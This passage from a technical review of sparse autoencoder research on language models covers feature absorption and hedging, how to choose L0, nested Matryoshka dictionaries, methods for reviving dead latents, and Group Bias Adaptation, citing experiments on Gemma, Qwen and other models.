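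Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an SAE with four latents on four features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could fire only alongside another, the SAE learned absorbed versions of those two and still recovered the other two.

The gap in the general latent can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied, its latent fired at 0.22 on an input where both features had strength 1, but didn't fire if the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. When the specific feature occurred alone 5 percent of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. An occasional exception to the hierarchy therefore weakens absorption but doesn't remove it.

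A larger dictionary reduces hedging because each concept is more likely to get its own latent. But it also increases absorption because it creates more specific latents, which can take over parts of general ones.

A strong enough penalty can eliminate the specific concepts altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family of concepts, such as types of fruit, that share a direction of length 1. Each also has a part of its own, of length α, at right angles to everything else. If k of them are present, coding each one separately has no error and costs λk under an L0 penalty. A single latent for the shared direction costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when

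λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for two concepts and 0.33 for four, so families whose members often appear together lose their specific latents first. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although here the general latent survives intact and the specific ones disappear. They trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data, and in 12 of 16 settings the switch happened within one step of the predicted budget. In the other four, all with large families, the dictionary kept both general and specific latents.

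### First letters in Gemma 2

The latent for words beginning with S that misses "short" comes from a systematic test in *A is for Absorption*. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction from labeled examples, on the activation vectors at the new words. The S probe gives a direction for "begins with S" that doesn't depend on any SAE.

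In an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the main latent for S had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of cases where it should fire that it does). No SAE in the collection matched the probes.

The decoder direction of the latent for "short" had a cosine similarity (the dot product of directions with length 1) of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "begins with S" information. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from what the latent added, so the model was using the latent's first-letter information.

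To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter. They counted a case as absorption only if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and had a direction that overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. It was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0.

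Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on other models. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent fires weakly. The metric also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token.

The kinds of errors the main latents made depended on L0, the average number of latents active per token. At low L0 they were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while at high L0 they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones. A label based on top-activating examples could be the same in both cases.

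### L0 set too low or too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, varied L0 while giving the SAE as many latents as there were true features. This separates the effect of limiting how many latents can fire at once from the effect of limiting how many exist.

Their smallest experiment had five features at right angles, each present on 40 percent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the correlated feature. When the correlation was negative, they picked up negative amounts of it instead.

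Negative components of other concepts could make an inventory of features hard to interpret. Most pairs of topics in a large corpus rarely appear together, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of Harry Potter. A list of the latent's top-activating examples would not show that component.

One experiment compared SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18 on data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. The SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed features in every latent, most severely in the latents for frequent features. The SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were correct.

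When L0 is too high, errors arise because several dictionaries can reconstruct the inputs equally well, whereas an L0 that is too low pushes training away from the correct dictionary. In the A and B example, if both latents may fire on every input, the directions B and (2, −1) can reconstruct (1, 0) and (1, 1) perfectly, just as A and B can. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore does not favor A and B.

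Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually changed L0 during training, from 20 to 11 in one SAE and from 2 to 11 in another. The SAE that started too high learned the correct features, but the one that started too low retained many incorrect ones. Raising L0 later in training may therefore not repair a dictionary if the early limit was too strict.

Calculations like these describe the best solution under a given loss, but training may not reach it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 L1 SAEs on 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In most of the ten settings tested, some features could occur only when another did. With only two such features, the best solution merges them. But none of the 200 SAEs had a latent that met the paper's strict definition of a merger, and none recovered the whole dictionary, although reconstruction was nearly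 perfect.

The codes were also 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. In one setting, about 78 latents fired on an average input that contained about 6 features. These SAEs were therefore much less sparse than those in which one would expect absorption, and their result looks more like the case where L0 is too high. This suggests that a two-feature calculation does not reliably predict how a large SAE will behave.

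### Searching for a suitable L0

In a language model, the true L0 is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a score that needs no labels. The score is based on how strongly inputs project onto decoder directions that should be irrelevant to them. A latent that mixes features responds to inputs that contain any of those features. In the A and B example, an input with only A has a projection of 0 on B, but 0.71 on "A plus B" rescaled to length 1.

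To calculate the score, they subtract the decoder's offset from each of b inputs and take the dot product of each result with every decoder direction. They sort all the dot products from highest to lowest, and the score is the one at position n × b. If n is well above the number of features on a typical input, the score should be close to zero in a clean dictionary. In the 50-feature experiment, the score was lowest at an L0 of 11, the correct value. The average overlap between pairs of decoder directions also indicated an L0 of 11.

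They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0 on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens per SAE. In both models the score rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. They also tested the SAEs on more than 100 classification tasks, using a probe that could read only a few latents, and performance peaked at about the same L0. For a second layer of Gemma, the corresponding L0 was 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

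The best evidence for these values is that the score agrees with the classification tasks even though it uses no labels. But the score assumes that features lie nearly at right angles. If a model stores related concepts along overlapping directions, even a correct dictionary will have large projections on inputs where those concepts are absent. Choosing L0 to minimize the score would then favor a dictionary whose directions overlap less than the model's do.

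The first-letter results also point to lower L0 values. The latents for letters had the highest F1 scores at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B's layers, and at 50 to 100 in the second half. The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because the two sets of SAEs differed in training and dictionary size, and the first-letter test used one latent per letter. Chanin and colleagues also warned against inferring a single best L0 from their averages, because the letters differed, so the best L0 for finding a concept may depend on the concept.

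Finding a suitable L0 still requires training many SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 during training to minimize the score, which worked on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. They recommend starting with a high L0 and lowering it, because of the damage a low L0 can do.

JumpReLU SAEs may need less precise tuning. On the synthetic data, a wide range of penalty coefficients led to an L0 near the true value. This may be because of how the cut-offs described in the previous section work. If all features fire at similar strengths, any cut-off well below those strengths keeps the same firings, so changing the penalty has little effect on L0. Language-model features probably vary much more in strength, so L0 should be less stable there.

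### Why better reconstruction can mean a worse dictionary

Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with less error at the same L0. The A and B example shows how this comparison can mislead. If the average number of active latents must stay below 1.4, an SAE with the true dictionary has to leave out B on some of the inputs where it occurs.

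| Highest average number of active latents | Error with A and B | Error with A and "A plus B" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

The absorbed dictionary matches or beats the true dictionary at every point on the plot, so a researcher who used the plot to choose between them would reject the true one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same with their 50 features. They built an SAE with the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary, although their directions barely resembled any feature. The true dictionary did worse than the trained SAEs only when L0 was below the true value of 11.

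Gated SAEs need about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs to reconstruct activations with similar accuracy. Comparisons like this show which method compresses activations more efficiently. If both SAEs have an L0 below the number of concepts in the inputs, however, some of that efficiency may come from mixing concepts. Lower error is useful for replacing a model's activations with the reconstruction, but it is weak evidence that the latents are the model's concepts.

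The problem isn't confined to a low L0. On the synthetic test set SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs that select latents by matching pursuit, the coder Perrinet used. These SAEs reconstructed the activations well without learning the true features, because the more flexible selection could exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are meant to prevent absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several dictionary sizes. The first m latents have to reconstruct the input on their own for each size m, and training minimizes the sum of the errors:

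‖x − x̂ₘ₁‖² + ‖x − x̂ₘ₂‖² + …

A specific latent later in the order can no longer fully make up for an inactive general latent earlier in the order. If the general latent does not activate on an input that contains its concept, the smaller dictionaries have a larger error.

With A and B, the nested dictionaries have one and two latents. The table adds the errors for three possible solutions.

| First latent, second latent | Error with the first alone | Error with both | Sum |
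|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "A without B", "A plus B" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (2, 1), (−1, 2), both rescaled | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

With nesting, the absorbed pair's total error is twice that of the true pair. Putting "A plus B" first would reduce it only to 0.6. But the pair with the lowest sum in the table has a first latent that hedges. The smallest dictionary is a narrow SAE, so training favors hedging there as it does in other narrow SAEs. The hedged pair has an L0 of 1.4, the same as the true pair, so counting active latents wouldn't rule it out.

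Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionary sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It used one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE split each letter across about three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70 percent of the variance, compared with 72 percent for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50 percent longer to train.

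For a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents included one that fired on words for girls and women, including names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general latent that still fired on the name.

The Matryoshka SAE would look worse than the BatchTopK SAE on a plot of error against L0. On SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, Matryoshka SAEs also reconstructed activations poorly, but their latents best matched and detected the features. This supports the idea that accepting a small loss of accuracy yields a better dictionary.

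In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues tried to balance absorption and hedging by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the sum. Absorption makes a general latent respond less when a specific feature is present, while hedging makes it respond more, so the right weight can make the two effects cancel. In a synthetic example with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 produced a nearly perfect dictionary. When the specific features occurred on 2, 20 and 50 percent of the inputs that contained the general one, no single weight worked for all three. The general latent showed slight hedging for the most common feature and slight absorption for the rarest.

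A weighted Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B used five sizes, each with a weight 0.75 times that of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. It did better than both a standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on several tests, including classification with few latents, and kept absorption low. The choice of sizes and weights also affects which features the SAE reports. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

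### Whether there is one correct L0

The synthetic experiments have a correct L0 because the experimenters decided how many features each input contains, but a language model may not have one. Its concepts may form a long tail with no clear end, and some may not be single directions. Whether the true features can be identified even in principle depends on further assumptions about the data.

Even with a fixed set of features, the right L0 depends on the size of the dictionary. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features, of which 34 are active on an average input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents on it, because real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the model has features. A perfect dictionary of 4,096 of those features would have an L0 below 34, because it would have no latents for the rest. An L0 of 200 for 32,768 latents on one layer of Gemma is therefore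 specific to that SAE and text, and is weak evidence of how many concepts the layer represents.

One L0 may not even suit all the latents in a single SAE. At an L0 of 750, most projections in Gemma were closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group of large projections appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. That could explain why JumpReLU SAEs, which have a threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

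Inputs also differ in how many active latents they need. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates the complexity of a text from its activation vector and allows more active latents for more complex texts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines which latents for a noun disappear when a prompt adds compatible adjectives. TopK makes some loss unavoidable, because each latent that the adjectives activate must displace another. A value of k that is right on average can therefore cause hedging on inputs with many concepts. BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the count vary between inputs, but the experimenter still chooses the average count for BatchTopK and the sparsity penalty for JumpReLU.

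A composite latent may also be correct. Bussmann and colleagues treat a latent for "red triangle" as a distortion if the model represents color and shape independently. But if later layers respond to the combination in a way they don't respond to its parts, the composite should count as one of the model's features. In the A and B example, the activation vectors are the same in both cases, so we can't use reconstruction or sparsity measures to tell which pair the model uses.

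The evidence for "short" is stronger, because a single probe direction identifies words beginning with S, including many that the probe never saw in training. This suggests that the model has a general first-letter direction and that the SAE split it. For other concepts, intervening on the model may not show which directions a correct dictionary should contain. Zhang and colleagues added directions for general categories and for their members to the activations of Pythia 160M, and both kinds shifted the model's preference for the general category by the same median amount.

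## Reviving latents that stop firing

Dead latents can leave an SAE with far fewer working latents than its nominal size suggests, and an SAE with too few latents merges concepts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* cites an earlier dictionary of 34 million latents in which only 12 million were alive. Researchers therefore use training methods that revive dead latents. These methods influence what the revived latents represent, because they direct each one toward something the rest of the dictionary reconstructs badly at that moment.

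### How latents die

Only active latents learn, so a latent that never fires gets no correction. Vafaii and colleagues speed up the learning of rare features by rescaling each correction according to the latent's expected activity, but rescaling doesn't help when the correction is zero. Their model avoids the problem by giving every latent a probability of being active that never quite reaches zero.

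A dead latent in an ordinary SAE can start firing again by chance. Its score includes the shared offset b, which keeps changing as the live latents are trained. Under TopK, the scores it competes against change too. But the ordinary loss does not push either change toward reviving it.

Latents can also die in large numbers at once. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) describes a collapse on layer 27 of the language model Qwen3-8B, in a sparse autoencoder that learned how strongly each latent's score should depend on the length of the activation vector. This dependence grew for latents that happened to fire more often early on, which raised their scores on long vectors and, with them, the cut-off for the whole batch. Other latents fell below the cut-off and stopped learning. About 43,000 of the 65,536 latents died within 500 training steps, and 83 percent were dead at the end.

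The initial scale of the scores also affects whether latents survive. On layer 8 of Mistral-7B, where activation vectors have an average length of about 6, Naihin and Stambler started with a scale of 64, and every latent died. On layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, where the average length is about 407, the same scale was too small, but the latents survived and training could correct the scale.

### When a latent counts as dead

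No finite amount of data can show that a latent will never fire again, so researchers choose a cut-off, such as 10 million tokens without a firing. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses 1,000 training steps. The table gives the chance that a working latent does not fire during a window, assuming its firings are independent.

| Activation frequency | Silent for 1 million tokens | Silent for 10 million tokens |
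|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | Practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 90% |

Real concepts cluster in particular documents, which makes long silences more likely than this.

The cut-off affects the inventory if revival acts on every latent that counts as dead. A latent that correctly detects a concept found once in 100 million tokens would count as dead most of the time under the 10-million-token rule. A revival method would then keep moving it toward more common content. The cut-off therefore sets a rough minimum for how often a concept must appear to keep its own latent.

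### Resampling

Resampling replaces a dead latent's direction outright. Bricken and colleagues used it for *Towards Monosemanticity*. At a few points during training, the procedure has four steps:

1. Find the latents that have been silent over the preceding stretch of training.
2. Measure the loss L(x) on a large sample of inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one input from the sample, with probability L(x)² / ΣL².
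4. Point the latent's encoder and decoder directions at that input, and reset its offset.

Squaring the loss concentrates the new latents on the worst cases. If 99 percent of inputs have a loss of 1 and the other 1 percent have a loss of 10, about half of the resampled latents go to that 1 percent. Longer activation vectors are also more likely to be drawn. If the loss is mostly reconstruction error and the same proportion of two vectors is missing from their reconstructions, a vector twice as long as the other has four times the squared error and is 16 times as likely to be drawn.

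The revived latent starts out pointing at a whole input, which usually contains many concepts. Other latents already represent some of these, so the revived latent begins as a mixture of concepts the autoencoder was missing and concepts it already had. Further training has to separate them.

### The auxiliary loss

The auxiliary loss revives latents gradually by training them to predict the error that the live latents leave. The SAE first makes its ordinary reconstruction x̂, with a remaining error r = x − x̂. It then takes the dead latents with the highest scores, up to a limit k_aux, and lets them make a second reconstruction of r alone:

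r̂ = sum of zᵢdᵢ over the selected dead latents

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + αs‖r − r̂‖²

s = min(number of dead latents / k_aux, 1)

The weight α is often 1/32, though *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives 0.1 as an example. The factor s, which *FineScope* (2025) also uses, weakens the term when few latents are dead. If k_aux is 256 and three latents are dead, s is about 0.01.

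A selected latent now has a nonzero activation in the second reconstruction, so its decoder direction can move:

dᵢ ← dᵢ + ηαs zᵢ(r − r̂)

This has the same form as the ordinary update, with the remaining error in place of the input. The encoder direction gets a correction too.

Revival may still fail for some dead latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses only the positive part of each dead latent's score, so a latent whose score is negative on every input gets no correction. The auxiliary term in that study directly changes only the selected dead latents and the common offset b, but changing b can alter the later scores of every latent, including those that never died.

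Because s depends on the number of dead latents, two runs that differ only in their random start can train with different auxiliary weights. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* avoids this by calculating one factor for all the runs it compares. At most 3 of each run's 16,384 latents were dead at the recorded checkpoints, so the auxiliary term had few latents to revive.

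### How timing changes a revived latent

The example with concepts p and q shows how much the timing of revival can matter. Latent A ended up midway between the two concepts, scoring 0.89 on each, and latent B died. The remaining error on p then points along "p minus q", and the remaining error on q points the opposite way. If the auxiliary loss starts only at this stage, B predicts the error best by adopting one of these two directions.

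Suppose B adopts "p minus q". If the SAE can use two latents at once, A and B together reconstruct p perfectly. The SAE then has one latent for what p and q have in common and another for how p differs from q, but none for p or q itself. Later training may change this. If only one latent can fire, as in the original example, B doesn't fire on p because its score of 0.45 is lower than A's.

Suppose the auxiliary loss had acted at the second step, when A first fired on q with a score of only 0.35, so most of q was still missing from the reconstruction. If B had turned fully toward the missing part, it would have scored 0.94 on q and 0.44 on p. A's scores after that step were 0.62 on q and 0.66 on p, so B would have fired on q and A on p.

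Resampling would have worked even at the late stage, because each input in this example contains a single concept, so B would have pointed directly at p or q. With many concepts per input, resampling would no longer point B directly at one concept.

With a 10-million-token cut-off, revival often comes late, because training does nothing to revive a latent until it has gone that long without firing. In the meantime, live latents can come to represent its concept. Naihin and Stambler found that the auxiliary loss made no difference to their cosine-scored SAEs in runs of 5 million tokens, as expected if no latent had been silent long enough to count as dead.

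### Dead counts with the auxiliary loss

The auxiliary loss can greatly reduce the number of dead latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found up to 90 percent dead without countermeasures, but only 7 percent, or about 1.1 million, in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4. That SAE also started with matching encoder and decoder directions, so the reduction wasn't due to the auxiliary loss alone.

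Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested the auxiliary loss on SAEs for medical search. They trained TopK SAEs with 9,216 latents on Google's Gemini embeddings, which represent each query or document as a single vector. They counted a latent as dead if it fired on none of the training documents or queries.

| Active latents per text | Dead without the auxiliary loss | Dead with it |
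|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 | 38 |
| 128 | 1,296 | 184 |
| 256 | 374 | Not tested |

The figures are averages over three runs. With the auxiliary loss and 64 active latents, the average of 38 dead latents is imprecise, with a 95 percent margin of ±116, but the drop from 2,713 is far larger than this margin. Allowing more latents to fire also reduced the number of dead ones without any revival method.

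The auxiliary loss added more than 2,600 live latents but did not measurably improve search. Bouchacourt and Brison scored how well each SAE ranked the first ten results, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the collection used for training, the auxiliary loss made no clear difference. On other collections, scores were worse in three of ten comparisons and about the same in the other seven. The largest drop was from 39.6 to 33.1, on a set of medical science questions. The revived latents may still have represented real concepts that these searches didn't need.

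The auxiliary loss was also on during the collapse on Qwen3-8B but did not prevent it. One reason may be k_aux, which limits how many dead latents the loss can correct on any one input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set k_aux to half the number of entries in the activation vector, a common rule that would give 2,048 for Qwen3-8B. The loss could then correct fewer than 4 percent of the roughly 54,700 dead latents per input.

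Naihin and Stambler prevented the collapse by changing how latents compete. They made every latent depend on vector length in the same way, apart from a small individual adjustment, and only 0.4 percent of latents died. Explained variance rose only from 72 to 77 percent while the number of live latents rose sixfold, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much of a dictionary is in use.

### Cosine scoring

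Naihin and Stambler's main proposal is to stop long activation vectors from dominating the competition in the first place. An ordinary score, leaving out offsets, is the product of three things: the length of the encoder direction, the length of the input, and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine measures how well the input's direction matches the latent's. Their encoder fixes the length of the encoder direction at 1 and learns how much the input's length should count:

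sᵢ = exp(β) ‖x − b‖ᵃ cos(x − b, eᵢ) + cᵢ

Here β sets the overall scale. If a is 1, the input's length counts in full, as in an ordinary SAE. If a is 0, only its direction counts.

Suppose one latent matches a vector of length 60 with a cosine of 0.8, and another matches a vector of length 400 with a cosine of 0.15. With a = 1 and the other terms equal, their scores are 48 and 60, so the worse match gets a place in the batch ahead of the better one. With a = 0.26, about the value training reached when all latents shared one exponent, the scores are 2.3 and 0.7, so the better match ranks higher.

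The case for ignoring length is that many language models rescale each activation vector before the next layer uses it. Naihin and Stambler found that swapping directions between random tokens changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths. Some length information is still useful to the SAE because it has to reconstruct the full vector. An early version that used only the cosine, with no learned scale, left 97 percent of latents dead.

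SAEs were then trained on 50 million tokens without the auxiliary loss. The cosine figures for Qwen3-8B are for the version that adjusts a separately for each latent.

| Model and layer | Dead with ordinary scores | Dead with cosine scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 7, 13 and 19 | 54–69% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 9 | 61% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 83% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 78% | 28% |

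The Gemma result suggests that unequal vector lengths, rather than a lack of concepts to learn, caused most of the dead latents. But in another experiment in the paper on layer 13 of Gemma, also with 50 million tokens, 20 to 41 percent of latents in cosine-scored SAEs were dead. That experiment varied how many latents shared an exponent, so the near-zero figure may depend on such settings. On Qwen, cosine scoring helped but left many latents dead.

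### Live latents and correct latents

SAEs with almost no dead latents can still differ in how well their individual latents classify text. With the auxiliary loss on, at least 99 percent of latents were alive in both the ordinary and the cosine-scored SAEs for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, and both SAEs explained 77 percent of the variance. But when Naihin and Stambler used the best single latent to classify texts on each of eight tasks, accuracy averaged 67 percent for the ordinary SAE and 81 percent for the cosine-scored one.

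Naihin and Stambler also looked for pairs of latents, one from each dictionary, that fired on the same tokens and had similar directions. Only 13.4 percent of the ordinary SAE's 64,450 live latents had a match in the other dictionary. The rest had 86 percent of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. They conclude that these latents mainly detect vector length.

That conclusion may be too strong. A missing counterpart doesn't make a latent wrong, since even two ordinary SAEs with different random starts disagree on many latents. The unmatched latents may carry information that the eight tasks didn't test. A language model judged about 20 percent of latents interpretable in each dictionary, so the cosine-scored SAE was no more interpretable by that measure. The ordinary SAE was also better at classifying sentiment, and cosine scoring lost its advantage in the deep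 layers of some models that normalize their activations differently.

The auxiliary loss may itself encourage latents that fire on long vectors, because long vectors tend to leave the largest errors to predict. But when Naihin and Stambler reweighted the ordinary SAE's loss to equalize the influence of long and short vectors, the gap in classification accuracy shrank by less than 7 percent, which suggests that this effect is at most a small part of the explanation.

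Synthetic data shows more directly whether live latents are correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching pursuit SAEs had no dead latents but failed to learn SynthSAEBench's true features. Matryoshka SAEs matched those features best but had the most trouble with dead latents at low L0, so ranking these designs by dead latent count would put the best one near the bottom.

Many of the latents counted as dead at low L0 still fired occasionally. They fired too rarely to reliably detect even the rarest features in the test set, which occur on about 1 in 2,000 inputs, or roughly 500 times in the million samples used to count dead latents. In a language model, by contrast, a latent that fires this rarely might represent a very rare concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training got stuck in a poor solution. The auxiliary loss may contribute to this, since it stops helping a latent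 as soon as the latent fires once, even if it almost never fires again.

They got better results by changing what dead latents have to predict. In a Matryoshka SAE, the usual auxiliary loss trains a dead latent from the smallest nested dictionary on the error of the full one, where more specific latents may already have covered the general concept it should learn. Their version uses the error left by the smaller dictionary instead:

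r = x − x̂ₘ

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. This left fewer dead latents and matched the true features better, especially at low L0. It is the best evidence here that the choice of revival target affects the quality of the dictionary. But the new target changed both the number of live latents and what they learned, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

There is little direct evidence on revived latents, because these studies compare whole dictionaries and don't report separate scores for the latents that died and came back. Researchers could test the effect directly by recording when each latent died and revived, then comparing its label score, its match to a true feature, or its consistency across seeds with those of latents that never died. The two groups would need similar activation frequencies, because latents that rarely fire get less training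 whether or not they have ever been dead.

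## Setting or learning how often each latent should fire

Reviving a dead latent doesn't determine how often it fires afterward, but two newer methods address frequency directly. Group Bias Adaptation sets a target activation frequency for each latent before training, while BeFOND estimates each latent's frequency from the data.

### From a penalty to a direct adjustment

Targets for individual units are older than SAEs for language models. *Group Sparse CNNs for Question Classification with Answer Sets* (2017) builds on an earlier kind of sparse autoencoder, which compares each unit's average activation ρ̂ with a target ρ and adds this penalty to the loss:

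ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

The penalty is zero when the average activation equals the target and grows in both directions, so it pushes the average toward the target from above and below. With ρ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.017 for an average of 0.1 and 0.041 for an average of 0.01. But like SparseNet's variance gain, the penalty doesn't control how often a unit fires. A unit meets the target if its activation is 0.05 on every input, or if it is 0.5 on a tenth of them and zero on the rest.

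*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) takes frequency control out of the loss. Its method, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), is the SAE training rule closest to neural homeostasis. GBA rescales every input to length 1 and uses one direction per latent for both detecting and writing. The ordinary optimizer trains these directions but not the latents' offsets cᵢ, which are the "biases" in the method's name. A latent fires when its match with the input exceeds −cᵢ, so lowering the offset raises the threshold.

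All offsets start at zero. Every 50 training steps, a separate rule adjusts them:

1. Over a buffer of recent tokens, measure each latent's activation frequency and its highest score, counting a negative highest score as zero.
2. If the frequency is above the target for the latent's group, subtract γ₋ times the latent's own highest score from its offset, but don't go below −1.
3. If the frequency is below one in a million, add γ₊ times the average highest score of the group's live latents, but don't go above 0.
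4. Otherwise, leave the offset where it is.

Here is one update for a group of three latents with a target of 0.1. The buffer holds 100,000 tokens, all offsets are −0.2, and both step factors γ are 0.01.

| Latent | Tokens on which it fires | Highest score | Change | New offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 0.6 | −0.01 × 0.6 | −0.206 |
| B | 500 | 0.4 | None | −0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +0.01 × 0.5 | −0.195 |

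Latent C's offset moves by the average amount for A and B because C has no positive score to set the scale. The size of A's correction depends on its highest score but not on how far its firing rate exceeds the target. If A had fired on half of all tokens with the same highest score, its offset would still have dropped by 0.006.

### A ceiling with a very low floor

Latent B fires at a twentieth of its target, but GBA doesn't correct it, whereas Földiák's rule and SAILnet would have lowered its threshold. GBA's "target" is therefore an upper limit, and its lower limit is so low that it only catches latents that are practically dead. If the buffer holds fewer than a million tokens, a latent's measured frequency can be below one in a million only if it never fired, so a latent that fires even once in the buffer gets no help.

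Unlike resampling and the auxiliary loss, GBA revives a dead latent by lowering its threshold, without changing its direction. What the latent learns next therefore depends on which inputs happen to pass the threshold. Lowering the threshold should nearly always make the latent fire, since a random direction has a positive dot product with about half of all inputs, and with an offset of zero the latent fires on all of those.

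Concepts differ in how often they appear, so giving every latent the same ceiling on how often it fires would suit some concepts badly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that represents both cats and marmosets. They divide the latents into equal groups with different ceilings. By default, there are ten groups with ceilings from 0.1 down to 0.001, and each ceiling is about 60 percent of the one before. These ceilings loosely resemble the individual set points of cortical neurons, except that each latent gets its ceiling before training.

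Some features occur on more than a tenth of tokens. Without a limit, the rule would keep lowering the offset of a latent for such a feature until the latent stopped firing. The lower bound of −1 is meant to prevent this. The inputs have length 1, so if the latent's direction also had length 1 and there were no shared offset, its match could never exceed 1, and a latent at the bound would still never fire. The bound therefore depends on the direction growing longer to keep the latent active. In the trained SAEs, several latents fired on more than 10 percent of tokens.

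### Results on Qwen2.5-1.5B

Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, using 100 million tokens of code or Wikipedia text. They compared GBA with TopK, an L1 penalty, and a single-group version of GBA. At the same average number of active latents, GBA reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and better than the other two.

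The targets also work as ceilings in practice, since the average latent probably fired at roughly a fifth of its target rate. The ten default targets add up to about 0.25, so with 6,600 latents in each group, L0 would be about 1,640 if every latent fired at its target. TopK matched GBA's reconstruction at a k of about 300, and the two methods reconstruct about equally well at equal L0, so GBA's L0 was probably near 300 too.

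With ten or more groups, adding more barely changed reconstruction or L0, and the lowest ceiling mattered little as long as the highest was high enough. A highest ceiling of 0.05 gave worse reconstruction, as one would expect if it cut off some common features. Chen and colleagues conclude that GBA needs almost no tuning, but reconstruction and L0 can stay the same while the features change, as they did in Perrinet's experiments on photographs.

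Seed consistency is a better guide to the features themselves. Chen and colleagues trained each method three times on the code data, at layer 26. They counted a latent from the first run as consistent if both other runs contained a latent with a similar direction, and varied the required cosine similarity from 0.6 to 0.9. GBA was more consistent than TopK throughout. The L1 penalty was more consistent than GBA in three of four comparisons and less consistent in the fourth.

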